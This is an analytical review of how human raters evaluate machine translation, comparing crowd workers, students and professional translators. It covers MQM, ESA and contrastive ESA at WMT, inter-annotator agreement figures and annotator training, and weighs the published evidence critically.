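The professionals' one miss for English–German was a swap of two systems that MQM had nearly tied, and for Chinese–English it was a tie.

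Crowd workers rated almost every translation about 5. In English–German, they gave Human-B 5.31, close to the professionals' 5.16. But they gave Online-A, the weakest machine system, 4.85, while the professionals gave it 3.32. So the two groups roughly agreed on how to score a very good translation, but the crowd workers were far more lenient with a poor one.

The crowd workers also ranked the Chinese–English Human-B seventh of ten, behind five machines, although this time they had no reference translation to compare it with. So comparison with a reference can't be the only reason WMT's crowd workers had ranked it last. More recently, Haq and colleagues had crowd workers rate WMT's 2022 German–English translations against a reference. The human translation came last of ten, whether the workers read the translations or heard a synthetic voice read them. WMT's own crowd ratings had put it sixth.

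However, some of the crowd workers' poor result for Chinese–English may be noise. They gave one rating per segment, or about 2,000 per system, while the professionals gave three per segment. In the simulation with MQM data, even professionals needed nearly twice as many ratings as the crowd supplied to rank this pair's systems reliably. For English–German, where both groups gave three ratings per segment, the crowd workers came close to the professionals' ranking and put two of the three human translations first. Two of their four misses involved Human-P, the paraphrase. So for ordinary translations into German, professional skill greatly widened the gap between human and machine translations but hardly changed their order.

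Plain scores also cost much less than MQM, even when professionals gave them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that pSQM "seems to be sufficient" for a campaign like WMT, and that MQM becomes necessary when systems are very close in quality. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), a paper on how a system should choose among candidate translations, professionals used MQM for the main results and a plain scale for the ablations (tests that change one component at a time), because the scale was cheaper and quicker.

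### Earlier tests of skill and context

In 2017, Sheila Castilho and others compared crowd workers with professionals in a project on translating online courses into 11 languages. According to the summary in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers gave machine translations higher fluency and adequacy scores than professionals did in every language, and corrected very little when asked to edit them. Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017) described the project's crowd task while it was under way. Workers first edited the translation, with the other questions hidden to avoid influencing them, and then rated it and marked its errors. If Castilho's comparison used this task, marking errors didn't make the crowd workers as strict as professionals.

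Earlier studies had reached more favorable conclusions about crowd workers. In 2009 Chris Callison-Burch found their combined ratings very similar to those of "experts", and in 2017 Yvette Graham and others concluded that crowd workers could evaluate systems on their own. But Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, point out that Callison-Burch's experts were developers of translation systems, who may not be good translators. Graham's study used translations from 2012 systems, and newer systems produce more fluent text, which makes their errors harder to notice.

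The argument became urgent in 2018, when researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that its scores did not differ statistically significantly from those of a professional translation. Bilingual crowd workers had scored isolated sentences, in random order, from 0 to 100. Toral's and Läubli's groups both re-examined the same translations with different raters and more context.

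Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers to rank three translations of each sentence: Microsoft's human translation, Microsoft's machine translation and Google Translate's. The raters worked through documents in order and could see the source sentences before and after. TrueSkill, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches, then turned the rankings into scores. These are the results for the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese:

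| | Professionals | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft's system | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.254 | 0.130 |

The professionals significantly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's machine translation. The researchers also preferred it, but not significantly. Nobody filled in an error form, so skill apparently made a difference without one.

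Five raters are too few to be sure of this. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two professionals was a native speaker of English, which may account for part of the gap. The kappa values cover only the first 18 documents, because one researcher stopped there. Over all 49 documents, agreement was 0.265 between the professionals and 0.196 between the two remaining researchers, a much smaller gap.

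The professionals were willing to rank a flawed human translation below a machine one. In a sentence about an event at the Los Angeles Central Library, the human translator had left out "downtown" and "history" and called the audience "participants". Both professionals ranked this version below Microsoft's machine translation, while two of the three researchers ranked them equal. Toral and colleagues offer the example as evidence that non-experts tolerate machine errors too readily, but the human translator made the errors in this case.

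The choice of test sentences also contributed to the apparent parity. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings for the texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher. Crowd workers had detected the difference even though they saw only isolated sentences, but including the easier texts obscured it in the overall results.

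Läubli, Sennrich and Volk kept the raters' profession constant and changed the context. They hired translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience to compare the human and machine translations, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole news articles of about eight sentences. Those who could see the Chinese source judged which version expressed its meaning better:

| What the translators saw | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
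|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The professionals significantly preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. Their skill wasn't enough without that context, because on single sentences they had no significant preference, just like Microsoft's crowd workers.

Leaving out ties, the translators preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 judgements of single sentences and 104 of 178 judgements of articles. A standard test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.01 for the difference. This direct test is needed because a significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences don't prove that the two differ. The test is generous in treating the judgements as independent, since two translators made all the sentence judgements and four made the article ones. Averaging over eight sentences doesn't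 explain the change, because the translators leaned slightly towards the machine on single sentences.

A rater who sees only one sentence of an article may have no reason to object to a name that the machine translates differently elsewhere. In a story about a Hong Kong festival, the machine wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. It gave an app called "WeChat Move the Car" three different names within six sentences. Context mattered less for fluency. Other translators, who compared the English texts without the source, significantly preferred the human version even when they saw only one sentence at a time.

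*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined both experiments and added an error analysis. A bilingual co-author classified the errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. Only 12 of the machine's sentences had errors that depended on wider context, such as a wrong pronoun, compared with 6 of the human translator's. But if such errors were spread at random, about half of the machine's eight-sentence articles would contain at least one.

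The same analysis suggests that professionals can detect errors without marking them. Microsoft's human translation left out content in 22 sentences, while a second human translation, which an agency had edited heavily for fluent English, left out content in 62. Other professionals, who only chose the version with the more accurate meaning, preferred Microsoft's human translation by 64% to 27% on whole articles.

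WMT adopted some of these recommendations in 2019, when it began showing raters the surrounding document and stopped using translated texts as sources. In English–Czech, a machine had beaten the human translation in 2018, but the human translation won in 2019. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues report that its lead over the same machine was 11–22% when raters scored single segments, 24% when they scored segments in context and 39% when they scored whole documents. Raters using ordinary direct assessment could therefore detect a larger gap when they saw more of the text. Haq and colleagues credit the studies of 2017 and 2018 with WMT's later move from crowd workers to professionals.

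### Students and professionals on literary translation

A newer study, *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025), compares students with professionals and also varies the rating method. It uses published human translations and the output of nine machine systems for 188 paragraphs of literature. One student per language pair rated every translation, both with an MQM error list and on a 0-to-6 scale. On a sample, the same students also picked the best and worst of four or five translations. Four professional translators, two of them with published literary translations, used the 0-to-6 scale on a sample. The table gives the percentage of passages for which raters preferred the human translation to the strongest machine systems.

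| Language pair | Students, MQM | Students, 0–6 | Students, best and worst | Professionals, 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| English–German | 35.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| English–Chinese | 45.8 | 25.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| German–Chinese | 30.0 | 25.0 | 95.0 | not rated |
| Mean | 42.7 | 42.5 | 82.1 | 94.4 |

Students did no better with the error list than with a plain score, and professionals using a plain score did far better than students using either method. Without German–Chinese, which no professional rated, the students' mean on the 0-to-6 scale rises to 48.3%, still 46 percentage points below the professionals'. Both groups ranked the human translations first on average, but the professionals rated them 1.8 points above GPT-4o, the best machine, while the students rated them only 0.4 points above it. Google's crowd workers and professionals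 had differed in the same way.

With one or two raters per language pair, one person's taste can change these figures substantially. The professionals also scored only the best few translations of each passage, which may have made the differences easier to see. Zhang and colleagues assume that the published translation is better, so a reader who prefers the machine's version counts as mistaken.

The students' results also show that the form of the evaluation matters. They favored the human translation 42% of the time, but 82% when they had to pick the best translation. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because a tie counts against the human translation and picking a single best translation rules out ties. Ties are common on a seven-point scale and when neither translation has a marked error. GPT-4o's translations had no marked errors in 16.6% of cases.

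The professionals had a different objection to error lists. Literary translators sometimes leave something out or slightly change a meaning on purpose, and an annotator who counts errors may penalise them for it.

### Do professionals agree more when they mark errors?

The main reply from MQM's side is about reliability. On Freitag and colleagues' seven-bin measure, professionals agreed more when they marked errors than when they gave a score from 0 to 6:

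| Language pair | MQM, average (range) | pSQM, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.584 (0.536–0.663) | 0.304 (0.221–0.447) |
| Chinese–English | 0.412 (0.356–0.488) | 0.169 (0.008–0.517) |

These differences are large, but their size depends on whether the agreement figures are corrected for chance, and Freitag and colleagues mention no such correction. Correction matters because German MQM scores cluster near zero. The machines' average was only 2.4, so most segments must fall into the bin for exactly 0 or the bin for scores up to 5. If two annotators each put 50% of segments in the first bin, 40% in the second and 10% in the third, they would agree 42% of the time by chance, and a raw agreement of 0.584 would shrink to about 0.28 after correction. If pSQM scores were spread over five points in shares of 15%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 10%, chance agreement would be 22.5%, and 0.304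 would shrink to 0.10. MQM would still have higher agreement, but by 0.18 rather than 0.28.

The lowest agreement between two pSQM raters, 0.008, suggests that the published numbers are already corrected for chance. If it were a plain proportion, two professionals would have chosen the same score for fewer than one segment in a hundred, which is hard to believe on a seven-point scale. It is easier to believe that they agreed about as often as chance predicts, which is what 0.008 would mean as a corrected coefficient. In that case, MQM's lead on this measure is probably real.

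Even so, the measure penalizes plain scores for constant differences between translators. If two translators put every segment in the same order but one always scored a point lower, they would never agree. MQM reduces such differences because its weights are fixed. The differences do little harm when ranking systems, since each professional scored all ten translations of a document. In the literary study, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among students by the order of their scores, which ignores constant differences. Kendall's tau was nearly the same for MQM (0.493) and the 0-to-6 scale (0.487). This result from students reading literature may not carry over to professionals reading news.

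MQM's second claimed advantage is that it separates close systems better. Freitag and colleagues give the example of DiDi NLP and Tencent in Chinese–English, which differ by 0.04 points on pSQM. They put the MQM difference at 0.19, although their published averages give 0.29. These differences aren't directly comparable because the scales have different lengths. The eight machine translation systems span 0.14 points on pSQM and 0.82 on MQM, so the two systems differ by 29% of the pSQM range and 35% of the MQM range (using 0.29).

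As a share of the full range, the gap between human and machine translations looks similar under pSQM and MQM. In Chinese–English, the gap between the worse human translation and the best machine translation is 58% of the range under both methods. In English–German, it is 20% under pSQM and 27% under MQM. Freitag and colleagues compared MQM's count of statistically significant differences with WMT's, but comparing it with pSQM's would be fairer, and they did not do that.

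### Translators who disagreed with MQM

Skill and context don't seem to be the whole explanation. WMT's English–German raters included translators and saw as much of the text as the MQM annotators did, yet they put only 29 of the 45 pairs in MQM's order. Google's crowd workers, using a plain scale, put 41 in that order. Some of WMT's raters were researchers rather than translators, but the group as a whole is unlikely to have been less skilled than the crowd workers.

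The crowd workers had other advantages, as they gave six times as many ratings per segment and their scale had written descriptions. More ratings would make the ranking of machines of similar quality more stable, and may explain much of the difference. They don't explain as well why WMT's raters ranked Human-P low. Professionals using a plain scale ranked it third, as did the MQM annotators.

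## The case for marking errors without classifying them

MQM annotators have to find each error, rate its severity and name its type, and any of these steps might make them more careful than raters who only give a score. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) argue that finding the errors accounts for most of this added care, and that naming their types mainly adds cost. Their method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps MQM's error marks and severity ratings but drops the error types, and annotators finish by scoring the translation from 0 to 100.

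Categories cost money because organisers have to write definitions and training examples, and annotators have to learn them. Kocmi and colleagues paid their MQM specialists twice the hourly wage of their other annotators, and such specialists are hard to find for many smaller languages. They add that annotators without a fixed list can mark a wider range of problems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) describes gaps and overlaps in the MQM standard, whose core version has 36 sub-categories. For example, it has both "Date format" and "Date/time" but no category for tautology, a common fault in Russian. Google's typology is shorter, so this criticism applies less to it.

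### Marks first, then a score

An ESA annotator sees the whole document and works through it segment by segment, highlighting every error in the translation. The highlights can be approximate. An error is minor if the wording, grammar or style could be better, and major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or use. For an omission, the annotator marks a "missing" tag after the translation. Google's MQM annotators mark the missing source words instead, which wouldn't work if the source were a video.

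With the marks still on the screen, the annotator then moves a slider. On this scale 0 means that no meaning survives, 33 that some does, 66 that most does, and 100 that meaning and grammar are perfect. New annotators practise on translations of a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside":

| Translation | What to mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside. | Nothing | 100 |
| The dog walked outside. | "walked", minor | 80 |
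| The dog stayed inside. | "stayed inside", major | 20 |
| The walked outside. | "missing" tag, major | 5 |

In another practice item, the translation is stiff but has no definite error. Annotators learn to mark nothing and still give it only about 70, so the score can reflect weaknesses that the marks leave out.

### Why ESA keeps the score

MQM calculates a score from the marked errors, deducting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Kocmi and colleagues' first objection to scoring their own marks this way is that the total grows with the length of the text. A paragraph with two major errors loses 10 points, and a paragraph twice as long with the same error rate loses 20, though the translation is no worse. By 2023 WMT's English–German raters were judging whole paragraphs of very different lengths.

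A total of marked errors can also count one mistake twice. One system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb *eingeben*, which means to enter data. The wrong verb also takes the wrong auxiliary (*habe* instead of *bin*), so the annotator marked two places. MQM's formula would penalize both, but someone giving a score can treat them as one mistake, and this annotator gave the sentence 70.

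The annotators' own scores support the formula more than these arguments suggest. Each annotator both marked errors and gave a score, so Kocmi and colleagues could work out which weights best predicted the scores. They found a ratio of 4.8 points for a major error to 1 for a minor one, almost exactly Google's ratio. The scores also correlated more strongly with the number of major errors (−0.52) than with the number of major errors per word (−0.37). So the annotators seem to have made little of the allowance for length that the first objection calls for.

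### The 2024 validation

To test ESA, Kocmi and colleagues re-rated part of WMT's 2023 English–German competition. The sample had 207 segments from 74 documents, each translated by 12 machine systems and in one human translation. Three separate groups of annotators, 28 native German speakers in all, rated the translations, two groups with ESA and one with MQM. WMT had already collected its own MQM marks and DA+SQM scores (direct assessment with labels along the slider) for these translations. The comparisons cover the 2,027 translated segments rated with every method, or about 156 per system.

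WMT's MQM marks served as the standard. The table shows how closely each method agreed with them on individual segments, measured by Kendall's tau.

| | ESA, first run | ESA, second run | MQM rerun | DA+SQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 8 bilingual speakers | 10 translators | 10 MQM specialists | WMT's raters |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.53 | none |
| Tau, using the annotator's score | 0.227 | 0.250 | – | 0.209 |
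| Tau, using the marks only | 0.170 | 0.236 | 0.189 | – |

At the system level, the 13 translations form 78 pairs. ESA and the MQM rerun each put 74 of these pairs (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's MQM annotators. DA+SQM did clearly worse. It put the human translation in the second group of systems, while WMT's MQM annotators put it alone at the top.

The tie between ESA and the MQM rerun is good evidence that error categories add little to a ranking. The rerun should have had an advantage because it used the same method as the standard, but it did no better than ESA. The result fits Freitag and colleagues' finding that the 2020 ranking barely changes if only major errors count.

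There is less evidence that marking errors helps. On individual segments, DA+SQM agreed with WMT's MQM better than the MQM rerun did, and only slightly less well than the first ESA run. Ties may be part of the reason. The MQM rerun averaged 0.53 marks per segment, so at least 47% of its segments had no marks and tied at a penalty of zero, whereas a slider can still separate such segments. The DA+SQM scores also came from a different campaign with different people. To show that marking helps, the same kind of annotators would have to score these translations with and without marking errors, and nobody has done that. Google's professionals had come close to MQM's ranking with a plain scale.

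Kocmi and colleagues also hid damaged copies of some translations among the rest, as WMT had done with its raters. ESA annotators gave the damaged copy a lower score than the intact one 86% of the time but marked the damage only 56% of the time. Some of the lower scores must be due to chance, since two slider scores for nearly the same text rarely tie. The damage lowered the MQM score in only 78% of cases, but the MQM annotators marked it 76% of the time. The MQM group therefore did better for someone who needs a list of the errors and not only a ranking, though its members were also the specialists.

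### Cost and agreement

The annotators' median times averaged 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM, which the paper reports as a 32% saving. Pooling all the annotators gives medians of 29 and 38 seconds and a saving of 23%. Wages affected the cost more than speed did, because MQM annotators earned twice as much per hour. An MQM segment cost nearly three times as much as an ESA one, but at equal wages it would have cost only about 1.4 times as much.

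Two months later, the same annotators rated the same documents again. The table compares how well they agreed with their own earlier ratings and how well different groups agreed with each other. Error recall is how often one annotation marks any error in a segment where the other annotation marks one.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, ESA | 0.149 | 0.403 | 69.6% |
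| Same people, MQM | 0.207 | 0.189 | 61.9% |
| Different groups, ESA | 0.254 | 0.482 | 66.6% |
| Different groups, MQM | 0.116 | 0.281 | 40.1% |

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA is more consistent on every measure, but on Kendall's tau, MQM annotators agreed with their own earlier judgements more than ESA annotators did. The comparison between groups also gives ESA an advantage, because both ESA groups used the same interface and saw the translations in the same order, while the two MQM groups did not. One MQM group also marked more than six times as many errors as the other. On Kendall's tau, ESA annotators apparently agreed with other annotators more than with themselves, an odd result that suggests these figures are noisy.

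The two MQM groups' marks overlapped in 50.2% of cases, and they overlapped and had the same category in 24.1%. When two people marked the same place, then, they named the same type of error only about half the time, which supports dropping the categories. But the marks had the same severity in only 23.7% of cases, so if poor agreement is a reason to drop categories, it is also a reason to doubt severities, which ESA keeps.

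### From a small test to WMT's standard method

The validation covered one language pair. All its annotators were hired bilingual speakers or translators, so it couldn't show whether ESA would work with an open crowd. WMT adopted the method anyway in 2024, using it for nine of the 11 language pairs and taking MQM ratings for English–German and Japanese–Chinese from the metrics competition (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

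ESA seemed to separate systems better than DA+SQM had. It divided 114 systems into 59 groups with significantly different scores, compared with 37 groups for the same number of systems the year before. It also used fewer ratings, about 750 per system instead of 1,400. The organisers warn that they can't credit all of this to ESA, because they changed much else that year, including the significance test. The new test compares two systems segment by segment, which usually reveals more differences.

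Human translations came first in five of the nine language pairs evaluated with ESA, compared with two of eight under DA+SQM the year before. The organisers take this as a sign that ESA works. But human translations no longer came first under MQM for English–German, where the two human translations ranked sixth and eleventh of 19, within a top group of 13. Machine systems had improved so much by then that a good method might well rank one of them above a human translation.

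The organisers call professional translators an "increasingly strict requirement", but their annotators were more mixed. They included researchers and students at Charles University for the Czech pairs, and bilingual workers from the crowd platform Toloka who had done well in earlier tasks for Russian, Ukrainian and part of the Spanish.

Popov and colleagues had other people re-rate a sample of eight English–Russian translations. One group, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used ESA. They didn't need a degree or experience in translation. A second group of 13 carefully selected professional translators used RATE, the researchers' own method, which has ten main error categories, five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

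| Annotators | Errors marked per segment | Minutes per segment | Groups of systems, by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's, using ESA | 0.65 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Popov's in-house group, using ESA | 3.34 | 2.46 | 6 |
| Popov's professionals, using RATE | 4.66 | 6.31 | 7 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the method. But the two ESA runs also differed slightly in setup. The in-house group saw all eight translations of a segment at once and had extra examples of Russian errors in its guidelines. Five of the paper's six authors work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight, although it came only fourth or fifth in the new rankings by score.

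WMT's annotators still ranked the systems much as the others did. By the published averages, they agreed with the in-house group on 24 of 28 pairs of systems and with the professionals on 25. Annotators who mark few errors can apparently rank systems well if they are about equally lenient to all of them. They lose precision, however, since WMT's slider scores for this sample could separate only the worst system from the rest. A score calculated from WMT's marks separated four groups, so the marks distinguished systems better than the slider did here, unlike in the German study.

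### What ESA leaves out

A developer can't tell from an ESA score what to fix. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues reply that ESA is for evaluation rather than diagnosis, and that someone can classify the marked errors later if necessary.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty a translation researcher had in analysing the marks in the English–Serbian texts. Annotators had left some words unmarked that don't exist in Serbian, and had marked passages that were correct. In some segments they had marked every word because the text was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and they gave these segments scores from 10 to 90. The researcher could not tell what many of the marks meant and annotated a sample of 40 documents again. Categories would have shown which marks were about the alphabet, but they wouldn't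 have helped with the errors that nobody marked.

A single score can also hide important differences, because a more accurate translation and a more fluent one can get the same score. When the professionals in Popov's study scored accuracy and fluency separately, they found that the best systems may be more accurate than the human translation but less fluent.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, WMT again used ESA, this time for 14 language pairs, and kept MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* again describes the annotators as professionals, but its detailed list again includes students and Toloka's workers. Two annotators rated each segment in the ESA pairs. The organisers stopped hiding damaged translations in the tasks because they considered this expensive and unreliable. Instead, they gave every annotator for a language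 pair one identical task so that they could compare the annotators.

Human translations reached the top group in both language pairs evaluated with MQM, but in only four of the 13 ESA pairs that included a human translation. Two pairs are too few to attribute the difference to MQM, especially since the languages, annotators and human translators also differed. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators, calls both methods de facto gold standards at WMT.

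For 2026 the organisers have changed the procedure again. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts several translations of the same document side by side. Annotators still mark minor and major errors and then score each translation, but the scale now has steps of five points and a fuller description of each range. The researchers tested this with professional translators on English–Japanese texts from WMT's 2025 test set. With three translations shown instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. But the annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly.

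The human translation came third of ten when annotators saw three translations at once, and fifth when they saw one at a time. WMT's own ESA annotators had ranked it first for this language pair. The new test used only part of the texts and fewer systems, but the result is another reason to think that a human translation's rank depends on who rates it.

WMT (2026) will judge automatic metrics against contrastive ESA marks and scores in every language pair, and no longer plans to use MQM. The organisers will present the results in October 2026. The published task descriptions don't require annotators to be professional translators. Even without the cost of MQM specialists, the organisers could not obtain human ratings for English–Korean, and they dropped English–Japanese from the metrics competition because they might not obtain ratings for it either.

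WMT also plans to provide no human reference translation for many language pairs, and encourages translators to edit machine output when they prepare references for the others. For these pairs, nobody will be able to test a rating method by checking whether it ranks an independent human translation above the machine translations.

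## Whether training in the typology helps translators find more errors

With ESA, WMT can hire annotators who have never learned a list of error categories. This saves money, but it may be a mistake if learning the list also makes people better at finding errors. For example, an annotator who knows that omission is a category may check the source for missing words, while one who doesn't may only look for phrases that sound odd.

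Training could help annotators notice errors, choose the same categories or agree on severity, but choosing the same categories affects the score less than the other two. In the German sentence where "boss" became "chef", an annotator who overlooks the error, or marks it as minor instead of major, takes off fewer points. Calling it a mistranslation or inappropriate terminology makes no difference to the score. So if training only taught annotators to use the categories in the same way, the ranking of systems would hardly change.

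In 2020, two of Google's six English–German annotators took off almost the same number of points per segment on average, 1.79 and 1.76, but divided them differently among the error categories. The first took off 0.82 for accuracy and often used the category for awkward style, while the second took off 1.21 for accuracy and hardly used the style category.

In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popovic and Burchardt (2014) investigated why annotators who classify errors agree so little. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), a study of English–Croatian translation, measured separately whether two annotators agreed that a sentence contained any error and whether they agreed on its type. A study of training would also need to measure these separately.

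### What the annotators learn

The MQM guidelines for research, as Freitag and colleagues summarise them, recommend teaching annotators to use the software and interpret the categories, perhaps with examples or decision trees. They also suggest checking annotators' competence on a calibration set of texts with known errors, and they recommend 30-minute sessions.

Freitag and colleagues describe their own annotators much more briefly, as "professional raters with MQM training". They don't say who trained the raters, how long the training took or how the raters did on any test. The study's instructions are five paragraphs and short definitions of the categories and severities, with no sample translations. They ran a pilot, but used it to improve the typology, adding the non-translation category and some sub-categories for local formats. Expert translators from the annotator pool had helped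 to adapt the typology, so some annotators may have known it well before they started.

Accounts of later campaigns add little. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes WMT's 2022 MQM annotators as 11 professional translators working for Google and four professionals at Unbabel with "ample translation experience". *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a project on Indian languages, gave its annotators instructions worded much like Google's. For *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, researchers at Apple left recruitment, quality control and training to an outside company. They conclude that human annotators need better training but don't describe the training theirs received.

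In *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), two experts for each task read a manual and marked errors in the first ten groups of translations. The researchers checked the marks and gave feedback, and the experts then reviewed their disagreements and revised their work. After two rounds of this, they marked the remaining translations independently, and two more experts reviewed the results.

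An earlier version of the study, *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), reports kappas of 0.257 to 0.544 for four language pairs, compared with 0.208 and 0.230 for Google's English–German marks on WMT's 2020 and 2021 data. The researchers attribute the higher agreement to their two-round procedure. But none of their four language pairs was English–German, so the languages and texts differed as well as the annotators' preparation. Their Chinese–English annotators agreed slightly less on where the errors were than Google's English–German annotators had (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.436 against 0.456 and 0.501). If the researchers measured agreement after the review, the reviewers' access to the earlier marks would also have raised it.

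Some projects require annotators to pass an exam before they start. In *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), annotators took a training programme and then had to score at least 95% on a 100-example exam before labelling omissions. When another professional relabelled a tenth of the data, the two sets of labels matched almost perfectly (0.97). But the task was narrow, since annotators looked for only one type of error and started from existing MQM marks. Those who passed the exam may also have been good at the task before the programme, so the high agreement doesn't show how much they learned.

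### Two trained groups with different standards

In the study that tested ESA, two groups of annotators experienced with MQM marked errors in the same translations, and one group marked more than six times as many as the other. We would expect similar counts if experience with MQM gave annotators a shared idea of what counts as an error. The table gives the figures Kocmi and colleagues reported, with the number of major errors calculated from their percentages.

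| Annotators | Method | MQM experience required | Errors marked per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's | MQM | Yes | 3.37 | 1.11 |
| Specialists in the rerun | MQM | Yes | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Translators | ESA | No | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Bilingual speakers | ESA | No | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups of annotators. They also suggest that their MQM specialists may have saved time by skipping minor errors. But major errors made up a third of the marks in both MQM groups, so the specialists marked fewer major errors too, in the same proportion. Either they missed most of the major errors that WMT's annotators marked, or the two groups disagreed about what an error is.

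The instructions may explain part of the gap. Google's guidelines, which define the categories that WMT's annotators used, call for marks that are "as fine-grained as possible", whereas Kocmi and colleagues told their annotators that highlighting the rough area of an error was enough. Someone following Google's guidelines might put three marks on a badly translated clause where someone following the other instructions puts one. Training could remove this difference, but only if both groups received the same training, which general experience with MQM doesn't ensure.

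The translators who used ESA marked almost twice as many errors as the MQM specialists, though they didn't need any experience with MQM. In Popov and colleagues' English–Russian study, the in-house group using ESA marked about as many errors per segment as WMT's annotators had marked with MQM in German. So annotators can mark many errors without learning a typology, and learning one doesn't guarantee that they will. More marks aren't always better, because some may be false alarms.

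When Kocmi and colleagues damaged translations, the MQM specialists marked the damage more often than the ESA annotators did. This may be because of their training, but the two groups also used different methods. Damaging a translation raised the average number of marks by about one in both groups, from 0.66 to 1.68 for MQM and from 0.85 to 1.86 for ESA.

The damage was also too obvious to test knowledge of a typology. In the paper's example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". The specialists may have been more careful, or more used to marking everything they noticed, without being any better at finding subtle mistranslations.

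### Two linguists and an untrained speaker

Nyalang and Debbarma (2026), in *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, report a large difference between trained and untrained raters. Three people rated a system's translations from English into Kokborok, a language of northeast India with about 1.5 million speakers. One was a linguist, one was a native researcher who specialises in Kokborok, and one was a native speaker without training. These are the kappas for each pair:

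| Raters | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Linguist and researcher | 0.672 | 0.677 |
| Linguist and untrained speaker | 0.134 | 0.109 |
| Researcher and untrained speaker | 0.004 | 0.019 |

Nyalang and Debbarma call two of their three raters, a linguist and a researcher, "trained evaluators", but they mention no course or practice in evaluation. The training seems to be their education in linguistics. The raters scored 50 sentences from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency but did not mark errors, so the study can't show how learning a typology affects the number of errors translators find.

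There was only one untrained rater, so the result may also reflect that person's habits. The untrained speaker's average adequacy score was 3.64, close to the linguist's 3.76 and the researcher's 3.84. The speaker was therefore only slightly harsher overall, and the low kappas come mostly from disagreement about individual sentences. We don't know who was right about them. Two specialists might agree because they both see errors that other speakers miss, or because they share a preference for formal grammar.

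### Teaching people who are not translators

Projects that can't hire specialists have to find out how much of a typology other people can learn. Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023), in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, collected ratings for 13 language pairs, nearly all involving an African language. Their annotators were bilingual native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, but weren't expert evaluators. During training, the researchers found that MQM was too complex for these annotators.

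The researchers therefore split the work into two simpler tasks. For adequacy, annotators compared the translation with the source and marked additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text. For fluency, they saw only the translation and marked unintelligible passages and errors in grammar, spelling and typography. After each task they gave a score from 0 to 100.

Each annotator practised on 20 examples, and the group then discussed any inconsistencies. The practice also revealed that the English–French and English–Swahili translations had almost no errors, so the researchers replaced them with output from a different system that made more mistakes.

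Afterwards, the annotators' scores agreed well, with average correlations of 0.797 for adequacy and 0.748 for fluency. But Wang and colleagues had first removed annotations whose scores differed by more than 34 points, a third of the scale, which would have raised the correlations even if the training had no effect. Some annotators also gave low scores without highlighting any errors, so practice didn't ensure they marked the problems behind their scores. The researchers report no agreement figures for the full version of MQM, so we can't tell how much the simpler version helped.

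An older project outside translation tested its annotators more thoroughly. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) taught crowd workers to mark errors in English news text written by people or language models, including GPT-3, then among the strongest. Their typology, Scarecrow, has ten categories, such as redundancy, bad maths and self-contradiction. They chose categories that people could learn in one to two hours and refined them in pilot studies, in which 30 crowd workers annotated 60 paragraphs a total of 750 times.

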